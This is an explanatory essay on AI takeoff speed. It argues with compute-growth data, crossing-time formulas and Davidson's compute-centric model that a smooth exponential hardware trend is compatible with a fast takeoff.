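# Why a smooth exponential hardware trend is compatible with a fast AI takeoff

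## What do "smooth", "continuous" and "fast" mean here?

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that is roughly as capable as humans, or that has a large effect on the economy, to AI that is far more capable. Researchers have argued for years about how long this transition would take. One argument is that because computer hardware has improved at a fairly steady rate for decades, AI must move through the range of human ability at a similarly gradual pace.

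Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system, or the capacity to perform them. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If compute starts at C₀ and doubles every *d* years, it reaches C₀ × 2^(t/d) after *t* years. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings, so compute with a doubling time of 18 months grows by one order of magnitude in about five years. An exponential trend is "smooth" when the measured values stay close to the curve, with no sudden jump in any single year.

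### The inference from hardware

In its barest form the inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Computing hardware improves smoothly, along a steady exponential.
2. The ability of AI systems depends on the hardware behind them.
3. Therefore takeoff will be slow.

The conclusion does not follow. Premise 1 fixes how often compute doubles. Premise 2 adds that ability rises with compute, and is silent about how much. Let *A* stand for ability and *n* for the number of doublings so far, which is t/d. Then

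dA/dt = (1/d) × dA/dn

or in words, the pace of AI progress equals the gain in ability per doubling, divided by the doubling time. The hardware trend supplies *d* and nothing else. Suppose compute doubles every 18 months. If each doubling carries AI across a twentieth of the distance between a weak human performer and the best one, the crossing takes 30 years. If each doubling covers half the distance, it takes three. The hardware chart looks the same in both cases.

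So the argument also needs the premise that each doubling of compute moves AI across only a small part of the human range. This premise is about tasks and algorithms, so records of chip prices cannot establish it.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in *Singularity Skepticism 2* (2018) against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines at an ever faster rate. Computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold under Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, but human life had not been transformed to anything like that degree. Felten attributed this to sharply diminishing returns. His example from AI was chess, where players' strength is measured on the Elo scale and a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64 percent. The ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while their computing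 power and the efficiency of their algorithms both grew exponentially. Felten found it "very plausible" that designing machines is like chess in this respect, though he granted that nobody can know for sure.

Felten's argument rightly focuses on the returns to compute. But a steady yearly rise in chess ratings shows only that progress was linear. How long programs took to get from the level of a weak club player to that of the world champion depends on how many rating points they gained each year and how many points separate those two players, and Felten's argument uses neither number.

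Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, reached a more conditional result in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a post about a talk he had given with Carl Shulman. If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level system will probably need about as much hardware as its makers can afford. That leaves little for extra copies, so the intelligence explosion will at first grow only as fast as Moore's law. If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas, and when they find them there is already enough computing power to run many copies of the system at once, or very fast ones. Sandberg expected a sharp takeoff in that case, although the smooth hardware trend is the same in both scenarios.

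The older "hardware argument" that Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* reaches a different conclusion, that cheap processing power will lead to human-level AI before 2060. This conclusion is about when human-level AI arrives and leaves the length of the takeoff open.

### Measures of takeoff speed

The word "slow" in the conclusion is as vague as the missing premise. Matthew Barnett wrote *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* to collect the competing meanings. When he asked people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff what they meant, their answers were often quite different from what he had assumed.

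The simplest measure of takeoff speed is elapsed time. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from a machine of roughly human level to one vastly more capable than all of humanity put together. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, reports that he called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Bostrom was interested in how much time people, including governments, would have to respond.

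Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test instead. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on. Otherwise, takeoff is fast. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. The test is therefore whether a period of very rapid growth comes before a period of extraordinary growth. Christiano expects that it will, while Yudkowsky, his best-known opponent on this question, expects no such intermediate stage.

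Because the test compares one doubling with another, it can part company with the clock in both directions. Kokotajlo, in a study for the research group AI Impacts, went through estimates of world output that reach far back into prehistory and looked for occasions when output had doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier in four times that number. The clearest case fell between 4000 and 3000 BC. Output doubled in those thousand years, and it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. By Christiano's ratio that counts as faster than a slow takeoff, and it lasted a millennium. (Estimates of Bronze Age output are of course rough.)

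The opposite case matters more for AI, and *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates it with a toy economy. AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output is set at 1, and AI output triples every year. The total first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81. Over those four years the total grew from about 1.01 to 2, just short of a doubling, and any ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. This takeoff therefore counts as "slow", even though AI goes from about a hundredth of human output to three times human output in five years.

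The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact on the world grows. Bostrom's measure tracks the first and Christiano's the second, which explains part of the mismatch between them.

Another meaning compares progress with the past trend and sets no fixed length of time. AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, defines a technological discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what extrapolation from the past would have predicted. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) The size of the discontinuity is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. In computer chess, for example, AI Impacts finds a jump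 in 2007 worth a bit over five years. Barnett reverses this definition and calls takeoff continuous if powerful AI develops roughly as people would have expected by extrapolating from past progress.

From here on, "fast" means short in calendar time, and "continuous" means in line with the past trend.

### Continuous or not, short or long

Once the two words have separate jobs, they can combine in any way, and the history of technology has examples of all four combinations.

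| | Short in calendar time | Long in calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuous** | Computer-generated faces, 2014 to 2018 | Speed of Atlantic passenger liners, over about eighty years |
| **Discontinuous** | Power of explosives, 1940 to 1945 | Height of the tallest structures, over about a century of pyramid building |

The faces in Barnett's example came from generative adversarial networks, a technique in which one neural network produces images while another tries to tell them from real photographs. The results were poor black-and-white pictures in 2014 and close to photorealistic by late 2018. Barnett argues that no project along the way leapt far ahead of the others, and that each paper made small improvements on the last and used more compute. He gives no measured curve, and the technique was new in 2014, so there was little past progress to extrapolate from. The case is weak evidence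 about trends, but it is enough to show that many small steps can fit into four years.

The other examples come from *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), an AI Impacts survey of 37 technological trends. Passenger liners got incrementally faster for about eighty years, up to the end of the First World War. Explosives took roughly a thousand years to go from about half the power of TNT per unit weight to about twice, and then in 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached around 4,500 times. The pyramids fill the least familiar cell. The tallest structures on Earth took seven thousand years to go from 5 metres to 13, and then five successive Egyptian pyramids raised the record to 146.5 metres in about a hundred years. Grace counts only the first of them, the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser, as a clear break with the trend, and treats the rest as a new, faster rate of growth. Even so,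 someone living at the time would have seen the building work go on for decades.

Unlike length of time, continuity depends on which measure one uses and which curve one extrapolates. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds that the bomb was about seven thousand years ahead of trend in explosive power per kilogram, but finds no clear sign of progress in explosive power per dollar. The choice of curve matters for the *Great Eastern*, a steamship from the middle of the nineteenth century that seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace finds that it was some 400 years early against a linear or exponential trend. But the warships she used for comparison had been growing along something more like a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising until it goes to infinity at a definite date. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern*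 was 11 to 13 years early.

World output raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Barnett concedes that the Industrial Revolution is awkward for his definition, because anyone who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated output in the nineteenth. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes ten thousand years of output as fitting a single hyperbola, and calls such growth "continuous, but fast". A feedback loop in AI research might look much the same. AI Impacts notes that each step would be only a little quicker than the one before, so strictly there would be no discontinuity, but if the growth rate climbed far enough, the people living through it could hardly distinguish it from one.

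### The trouble with "slow"

Christiano called his gradual scenario "slow takeoff", and people came to use the phrase for the continuous view in general. They also called the economist Robin Hanson's position "slow" because he argued that no single AI project would outrun the rest of the world. But Hanson also thinks machine intelligence could make the economy double every few months, and Barnett objects that the label misdescribes Hanson's view.

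Much of the appeal of inferring a slow takeoff from hardware trends comes from the word "slow". A smooth trend in chips is some reason to expect continuous progress in AI. If continuous progress is called "slow takeoff", the argument seems to show that takeoff will last for decades, even though none of its premises are about duration.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* uses Mount Everest to show that continuous change can still be steep. The mountain's face is continuous, since points a millimetre apart are at almost the same height, but it is too steep to ski safely. The essay is Scott Alexander's account of a model by Tom Davidson, a researcher then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Alexander had previously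 called this kind of takeoff "slow", but he took that back. He added that on a graph of the two scenarios, the "slow" curve is higher at every point, because early AI systems are already speeding up research while the "fast" curve stays flat until a breakthrough. This is true if the breakthrough comes late, but a breakthrough next month would put the "fast" curve ahead.

In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objected strongly to the term "slow takeoff". He had long thought it meant a takeoff that takes more calendar time, but he had come to weakly expect a smooth takeoff to take less, because AI would contribute to AI development from early on. He feared that policymakers new to the subject would hear "slow" and conclude that they had plenty of time. He asked people to say "smooth" and "sharp" instead, or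 "soft" and "hard". His only objection to "continuous" and "discontinuous" was that they have more syllables.

Some readers replied that Raemon had himself conflated the steepness of takeoff with its date. Someone who leaves Los Angeles by car on Monday may reach New York before someone who flies there on Friday, even though planes are faster than cars. On this view, "fast" describes the slope of the curve and "soon" its position on the calendar, and any combination of the two is possible. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* has one of the less obvious combinations in its title. It also interprets "slow takeoff", as used by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to mean slow and continuous. One defender of the old usage eventually conceded that people do hear "fast" as "soon" when the question is how soon AI will arrive.

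## How fast is computing growing, and how much does each doubling add?

In the formula for the pace of AI progress, *d* is the doubling time of compute, but several quantities are called compute, and they grow at very different rates. The argument for a slow takeoff relies on the falling price of computing, which has the oldest record. AI developers have increased the compute used for their largest systems much faster than prices fell, mostly by spending more money. They have also learned to get more out of each operation.

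### Four growth rates

The price-performance of AI chips, meaning the computing performance a dollar buys, grew about 49 percent a year after inflation between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 percent confidence interval for annual growth is 36 to 66 percent. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculated this by dividing the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them.

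Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, because equal distances up the axis represent equal multiplications. Price-performance follows its line only roughly. It rose 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then about doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. A straight line through the twelve quarterly values accounts for about 86 percent of the variation in their logarithms. The value for early 2023 is about 28 percent above the line, and the value for the third quarter of 2024 is about 20 percent below it.

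Over longer periods these spurts average out. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, does about 37 times as much computing per dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, which is also growth of about 49 percent a year. An earlier Epoch AI study of graphics processors found that computing per dollar doubled more slowly, every 2.46 years overall and every 2.07 years for the processors used in machine learning.

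Training compute, the second quantity, has grown much faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that it has grown by a factor of 5 a year for the largest language models since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval is 4 to 6. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same rate and calculates that five more years of it would multiply training compute by roughly 3,000. The growth rate has also been fairly stable. For a broader group of notable models, Epoch AI found growth by a factor of 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024, with an interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Estimates over short periods are much less precise. The same data from February 2022 onwards gave a factor of 4.4, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8.

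The third quantity is the total capacity of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database measures it in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many operations per second. The total had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch counts delivered chips, some of which are not yet in a data centre. Capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026.

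This growth slowed after 2023. New capacity sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and Epoch AI finds that it has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. An older Epoch AI estimate, a factor of 3.3 a year, fitted a single growth rate to all quarterly sales since 2022, so it averages the faster and slower periods.

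The second and third rates cannot both last. If the largest training run grows by a factor of 5 a year and the world's capacity by 2.6, the run's share of that capacity nearly doubles every year. Developers can postpone the problem by training for longer, but they also want to release products, which limits how long a run can last. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* discusses this limit.

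Effective compute, the last of the four, treats better software as if it were extra hardware. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the training compute, a developer who keeps the old budget has ten times as much effective compute. Each year, effective compute therefore grows by the growth factor for training compute multiplied by the one for software efficiency. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10 for the software factor, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. If training compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows about 50-fold, with a range of 10-fold to 250-fold across that interval. Other sources use lower figures. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses about 15-fold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a software factor of 2 to 6, which implies 10-fold to 30-fold.

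| Quantity | Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Fit to a straight line on a logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance, 2023 to 2025 | 1.49 | 1.7 years | Rough: nearly flat, then steep |
| Compute of the largest training runs, since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 months | Fairly stable slope over long periods |
| Total AI computing capacity, latest year | 2.6 | About 9 months | Bends after 2023 |
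| Effective compute | About 50 (10 to 250) | About 2 months (1.5 to 3.6) | Unknown |

### How little of the growth comes from cheaper chips

Growth factors multiply, so their contributions are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude, which add. Training compute grows by 0.70 orders of magnitude a year. Price-performance contributes 0.17 of that, so cheaper computing explains about a quarter of the growth. Higher spending explains nearly all the rest. Training costs have risen by a factor of 3.5 a year, according to Epoch AI, and multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual improvement in price-performance gives 5.2, close to the growth factor of about 5 for training compute. If software progress is also counted, price-performance accounts for an even smaller share of the total.

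| Software factor per year | Growth in effective compute | Share from price-performance | Share from more chips and longer runs | Share from software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10-fold | 17% | 53% | 30% |
| 10 | 50-fold | 10% | 31% | 59% |
| 50 | 250-fold | 7% | 22% | 71% |

The decades-long trend that the slow-takeoff argument starts from accounts for between a fourteenth and a sixth of current growth. Ten years of price-performance gains at 49 percent a year multiply computing by about 54. At its present rate, training compute grows that much in two and a half years. But budgets cannot grow by a factor of 3.5 a year for very long, and if they stopped growing, growth in training compute would slow to roughly the rate at which chips improve.

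The software share is the weak part of this calculation. The estimates of software progress that Epoch AI collected range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. One method is to compare models that reached the same level of performance and measure how much less compute the later ones needed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that this method gives reductions between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10, and describes it as "quite unreliable". For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the gain over twelve months would be 5¹², or about 240 million. More plausibly, the two companies had methods of different quality at the same time.

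The alternative is to fit a statistical model that relates compute, performance and release date. These models have tended to assume that software improves exponentially with time and is equally good in every lab. The Epoch essayist made this assumption in an earlier paper and now calls it "clearly false". Parker Whitfill, a critic of that paper, argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. These models also cannot show that effective compute follows a straight line, because they assume it does.

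Neither method captures much of the progress in post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a finished product, because companies publish too little about the compute it uses. Some apparent progress also comes from incomplete accounting. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, which reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without advancing the best systems. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities for 3 percent of the compute, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

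Software and compute are also probably not separate factors. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from needing 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations to 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. At the scale of the largest models of 2023, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the efficiency gain they measured, counted in logarithms.

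One estimate puts the total gain from software over about a decade at roughly 3,360-fold. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues found 22,000-fold, and Moore's law gives 32-fold over ten years. For a small model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, though, software may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than hardware did. These results are extrapolated from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸ operations to models trained with 10²³. If the results hold up, some of the progress attributed to software happens only because companies keep buying more compute, and that progress would slow down if companies stopped.

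There is still decent evidence that software improves several-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, its 2020 model, but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The Epoch AI essay derives a 2- to 5-fold gain a year from that comparison. A tenfold gain a year is harder to believe, because it would compound to a million-fold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and their designs do not look that different. Better training data may account for part of the gap.

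### The arithmetic of doubling

Suppose a factory makes 1 chip in its first year, then 2, 4 and 8. The first three years together produced 7 chips, one fewer than the fourth year alone. The pattern continues for as long as output doubles:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1

If output doubles every year, each year's output equals all earlier output combined plus the first year's output. When a stock doubles from *S* to 2*S*, it grows by *S*, as much as there was before.

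If the stock of computing *S* grows by a factor *g* per period, it becomes *gS*, so each period adds (*g* − 1) times the existing stock. At 40 percent a year, *g* is 1.4, and a year adds two fifths of what exists at its start. Two years multiply the stock by 1.96, so it takes slightly more than two years to add as much computing as there already is. Each year adds as much as all of history only if the stock grows by at least 100 percent a year.

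The world's AI computing capacity is currently growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, which means it adds 1.6 times its existing capacity in twelve months. From a starting stock of 15 million H100 equivalents, that is another 24 million. At this rate, about 85 percent of the stock (1 − 1/2.6²) would be less than two years old even if chips never wore out. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its records do not need to go back very far. The compute used in the largest training runs grows faster, by a factor of five a year, so each year's largest run uses about four times as much compute as the largest runs of all previous years combined.

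### Does the size of the next doubling matter?

Figures like these don't by themselves show that a takeoff is near or that it will be fast. Even if the next doubling adds as much computing as the world has ever had, the next few years could still resemble the last few.

But a doubling in 1960 also added as much computing capacity as already existed, and no takeoff followed. This property holds at every point of an exponential, so it does not distinguish one date from another. If capacity doubles every *d* years, moving *s* years along the curve multiplies every value by 2^(s/d), so the curve from today onwards has the same shape as the curve from 1960 onwards, in larger units. The bend where growth seems to take off on an ordinary chart is an effect of the scale, and redrawing the axis can move it to another decade.

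Absolute amounts start to matter when there is something fixed to compare them with, such as the electricity supply. Doubling the world's few thousand computers in 1960 did not strain the power grid. The Decoder reported that the 15 million H100 equivalents need more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. Doubling that stock with equally efficient chips would require generating another 10 gigawatts.

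Work can behave in the same way, as in the toy economy where AI output tripled every year. If human output stays constant and AI output is proportional to computing capacity, which grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, AI output rises from 1 percent of human output to match it in 4.8 years. But the starting point matters as much as the growth rate. Starting from a millionth of human output, the same growth takes over 14 years, and hardly anyone would notice it for most of that time. Estimating how close the change is therefore requires knowing the present level of AI output, which can't be inferred from the shape of the curve.

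Many effects of compute seem to depend on its logarithm instead. Each doubling then contributes the same amount, even though the latest one adds more operations than all the earlier ones combined. Redwood Research's rough guesses include one effect of each kind. For every tenfold increase in effective compute, an AI company might get three times as many copies of its system and also raise each copy's skill by about 1.2 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a unit of spread. In a normal distribution, about 84 percent of people are below one standard deviation above the average.) After six tenfold increases, there are 729 times as many copies, two thirds of them added in the last step. Skill has risen by 7.2 standard deviations, with only a sixth of the gain coming from the last step. Redwood attaches "huge error bars" to the skill figure, but the contrast does not depend on the exact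 numbers.

Benchmark scores tend to grow more like skill than like the number of copies. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, has risen linearly by about 14 points a year since September 2024, while the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing exponentially. This is only suggestive, because points on such an index have no natural size.

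Everyday life fits the same pattern. The growth in computing power that Felten cited is about 33 doublings. If the benefits had been proportional to computing power, the last doubling would have changed people's lives as much as the first 32 combined, and it plainly did not.

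## How long does a steady trend take to cross the human range?

On a task that both people and machines can do, the human range is the span between two chosen levels of human performance, such as those of a weak amateur and the best player in the world. AI needs a certain amount of compute, C₁, to play like the amateur and a larger amount, C₂, to play like the champion. The compute width of the range is the ratio W = C₂/C₁, the factor by which compute must grow for AI to go from the amateur's level to the champion's.

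If compute grows by a factor *G* every year, it gets from C₁ to C₂ in *T* years, where

C₁ × G^T = C₂

Dividing both sides by C₁ and taking logarithms gives

T = log₁₀(W) / g

Here *g* is log₁₀(G), the growth of compute in orders of magnitude a year. The crossing time is a distance divided by a speed.

| Compute width *W* | Doubling every two years (g = 0.15) | Fivefold a year (g = 0.70) | Tenfold a year (g = 1) |
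|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 years | 1.4 years | 1 year |
| 100 | 13 years | 2.9 years | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 27 years | 5.7 years | 4 years |
| 100 million | 53 years | 11.4 years | 8 years |

The slowest rate is close to the traditional pace of Moore's law, and fivefold a year is about how fast the largest training runs have been growing. All twelve entries assume a smooth exponential, yet the crossing times range from one year to more than half a century. A chart of hardware progress can help to choose the column but not the row.

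Because *T* depends on the logarithm of *W*, a rough estimate of the width is often good enough. A tenfold error in *W* changes *T* by 1/g years, which is less than a year and a half at fivefold annual growth but almost seven years at the slowest rate.

### The formula in a forecast

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) starts from the same division. The range behind Davidson's three-year estimate runs from AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. He measures the width of this range in orders of magnitude of effective compute and calls it the "effective FLOP gap" (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation).

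His full *Takeoff speeds report* works through an example in which, with the algorithms of 2020, the weaker AI would take 10³⁰ operations to train and the stronger one 10³⁶. Spending on training grows at 30 percent a year, and computing per dollar and software efficiency each grow at 40 percent. These rates are continuously compounded, so they add up to 110 percent growth in effective compute, which is a factor of e^1.1, or about 3, every year. That is just under half an order of magnitude a year, so the six orders of magnitude between the two AIs take about 13 years.

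Davidson's best guess for the gap is smaller, about four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. At half an order of magnitude a year, crossing it takes eight years, without counting any help from AI in AI research. That rate is an average, since he expects growth of about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers can still increase the share of the world's chips used for one training run, and about 0.4 once they can't. A gap of two orders of magnitude would therefore take only two or three years to cross. The formula still works when growth varies, provided *g* is the average over the crossing.

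In his post *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gives about a 15 percent chance that takeoff lasts less than a year even if progress is continuous. To cross a range of width *W* in a year, compute has to grow by more than a factor of *W*. He thinks effective compute will probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and could grow 100-fold. Even at 100-fold, four orders of magnitude take two years, so a takeoff of under a year needs a narrower gap or faster growth.

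### Four kinds of returns

Nothing so far depends on how ability rises between the two ends. Suppose the compute width is 10,000 and compute grows tenfold a year, so the crossing takes four years. The next table shows what percentage of the human range AI has covered under four kinds of returns to compute.

| Returns to compute | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
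| Linear | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |
| Power law (square root) | 2% | 9% | 31% | 100% | 318% |
| Logarithmic | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 125% |
| Threshold | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With linear returns, ability is proportional to compute. Under a power law, ability is proportional to compute raised to a fixed power. The power here is one half, so 100 times the compute gives ten times the ability. With logarithmic returns, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of ability. In the threshold case, AI ability stays at the bottom of the human range until compute reaches a critical level, C₂ in this example, and then jumps to the top.

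All four reach 100 percent in year four, because *T* depends only on how much compute AI needs at the bottom and top of the range. The type of returns determines how those four years are spread across the range. Under linear returns, AI spends three years in the bottom tenth and covers the upper half in a single doubling of compute, which takes less than four months. Under logarithmic returns, each quarter of the range takes a year. A year after reaching the top, AI with linear returns is ten times as far above the bottom as the best human, while AI with logarithmic returns has gained only another quarter of the range.

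The kind of returns affects the crossing time only through *W*, so it matters when *W* has to be calculated from differences in ability. If the best human is *R* times as good as the weak amateur and ability follows a power law with exponent *a*, then *W* = *R*^(1/*a*). For *R* = 10, *W* is 10 under linear returns, 100 if the exponent is a half and 10,000 if it is a quarter. If returns are logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in compute adding *b* points, then a range *D* points wide gives *W* = 10^(*D*/*b*).

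If reaching the critical level of compute had lifted AI from below the amateur to above the champion in one step, C₁ and C₂ would be equal. *W* would then be 1 and the crossing time would be zero, even though the hardware trend was still smooth.

### "Returns are logarithmic"

There is good evidence that returns to compute diminish in many fields. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects records of computing power and performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Economists usually assume a power law between inputs and outputs. Under a power law, exponential growth in compute still produces exponential growth in output, only at a lower rate. With an exponent of a half, if compute grows tenfold a year, output grows about 3.2-fold a year.

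The five fields did worse than that, with performance rising linearly while computing power rose exponentially. Ten times the computing power improved three-day weather forecasts by a third of a degree and raised the match between simulated and real proteins by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. Computing power accounted for 49 to 94 percent of the improvement, depending on the field. These are correlations from historical records, and algorithms were improving over the same period, though the researchers argue that the relationship is causal.

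In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, partly on the grounds that hardware brings diminishing returns. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper cites Thompson and colleagues' results and adds, in a comparison much like Felten's, that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent.

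This is a good argument against linear returns, but the crossing can still be short or long if returns are logarithmic. Suppose the weak amateur scores 40 points below the champion on some test. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 40 points, *W* is 10. If it adds 5 points, *W* is 100 million. Returns are logarithmic in both cases, but with compute growing fivefold a year, AI crosses the range in 1.4 years in the first case and 11.4 years in the second.

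Thorstad's point is stronger against the hypothesis he actually criticises, which concerns what happens beyond the human range. With logarithmic returns and steady growth in compute, ability rises by *b* × *g* points every year, whether AI is below, inside or above the human range. The crossing may be short, but AI does not accelerate during it. If the crossing takes 1.4 years, AI was five human ranges below the bottom seven years before it entered, and it will be five above the top seven years after it leaves. For progress to speed up, either compute must grow faster than a steady exponential or returns must be better than logarithmic.

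### Steep compared with what?

Whether a third of a degree per tenfold increase in compute is a fast rate of improvement depends on how much human forecasters differ. If the best human forecaster beat a mediocre one by a third of a degree, AI would need ten times the compute to cross that range. If the difference were two degrees, it would need a million times the compute.

Whether returns are linear or logarithmic depends partly on the units. Suppose a test score rises by 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute. If we call a system "ten times as able" whenever it scores 20 points more, ability is proportional to compute and returns are linear, although the machines and their answers haven't changed. The new scale doesn't change how much compute AI needs to match the amateur or the champion, so *W* and the crossing time stay the same.

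The human range is the natural yardstick for takeoff, but people dispute how long it is. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argues that a scale of intelligence running from "village idiot" to Einstein is parochial, because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and the distance between them is tiny compared with the distance from either to a chimpanzee. When he showed a diagram of this argument at the 2006 Singularity Summit, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

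Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) lists several measures that might support Yudkowsky's view, including the number of neurons, differences in brain structure, the amount of evolution it took to produce the difference, and performance on various tasks. These measures may not agree with one another, and they may not track compute. Two people's brains can be nearly identical in design, yet a machine built on other principles could need 10,000 times as much compute to match the more capable person as to match the other.

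Davidson's estimates for his own range show how widely such measures can differ. Data on brain size suggest to him that a brain 10 percent bigger brings about 5 extra IQ points. "Extrapolating heroically", he gets about 120 extra points from a brain ten times bigger. He thinks that would be enough to cross his gap, which implies a width of one or two orders of magnitude. Another argument considers how long a model must work on a task before anyone can tell whether a change has improved the model. If AI can learn some jobs from one-second exercises but needs year-long ones for others, the harder training takes about 30 million times as much compute, since a year has about 30 million seconds. That makes the gap at least 7.5 orders of magnitude. At fivefold annual growth, the brain-size argument gives a takeoff of 1.4 to 2.9 years, and the training argument gives nearly 11. Davidson puts little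 weight on either argument.

### What the formula assumes

The formula takes *g* as given. If AI speeds up the research that increases effective compute, *g* rises during the crossing and *T* is shorter than in the table. If developers run out of money, *g* falls. A sudden discovery could also break the steady trend. For example, an algorithm that made training a thousand times more efficient overnight would shorten the distance by three orders of magnitude. Davidson tentatively gives about a 6 percent chance of a jump around the human range equal to more than ten years of earlier progress.

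This calculation assumes that both ends of the range stay fixed, but human experts improve too, sometimes by studying machines. If the compute needed to match the best human rises by *m* orders of magnitude a year, AI gains on the top at only *g* − *m*, and the crossing takes log₁₀(*W*)/(*g* − *m*) years. With a width *W* of 10,000 and *m* = 0.1, an increase of about 26 percent a year, the crossing lengthens from 5.7 years to 6.7 if compute grows fivefold a year, and from 27 years to 79 if compute doubles every two years.

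The formula also assumes that ability follows compute without delay. If developers always need a year to turn new compute into a working system, AI reaches both the bottom and the top of the human range a year late, and the time between them stays the same. The crossing time changes only if the delay changes along the way. Davidson expects weaker systems to take longer to put to use than stronger ones, which would shorten the crossing as seen from outside the laboratory. But he also expects the ordinary friction of developing and deploying AI to make takeoff about 30 percent longer than his model calculates.

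The hardest assumption to defend is that ability lies on a single scale. Astral Codex Ten runs into this problem when estimating the size of Davidson's gap. Perhaps people of low ability can do 20 percent of jobs. The gap would then be about as wide as the difference between them and clever people, which is less than one order of magnitude judging by brain size. But AI could already write coherent, well-spelled essays that many people could not, and it still could not do those people's jobs. Davidson acknowledges that his model puts everything on one scale and that this makes its takeoffs faster.

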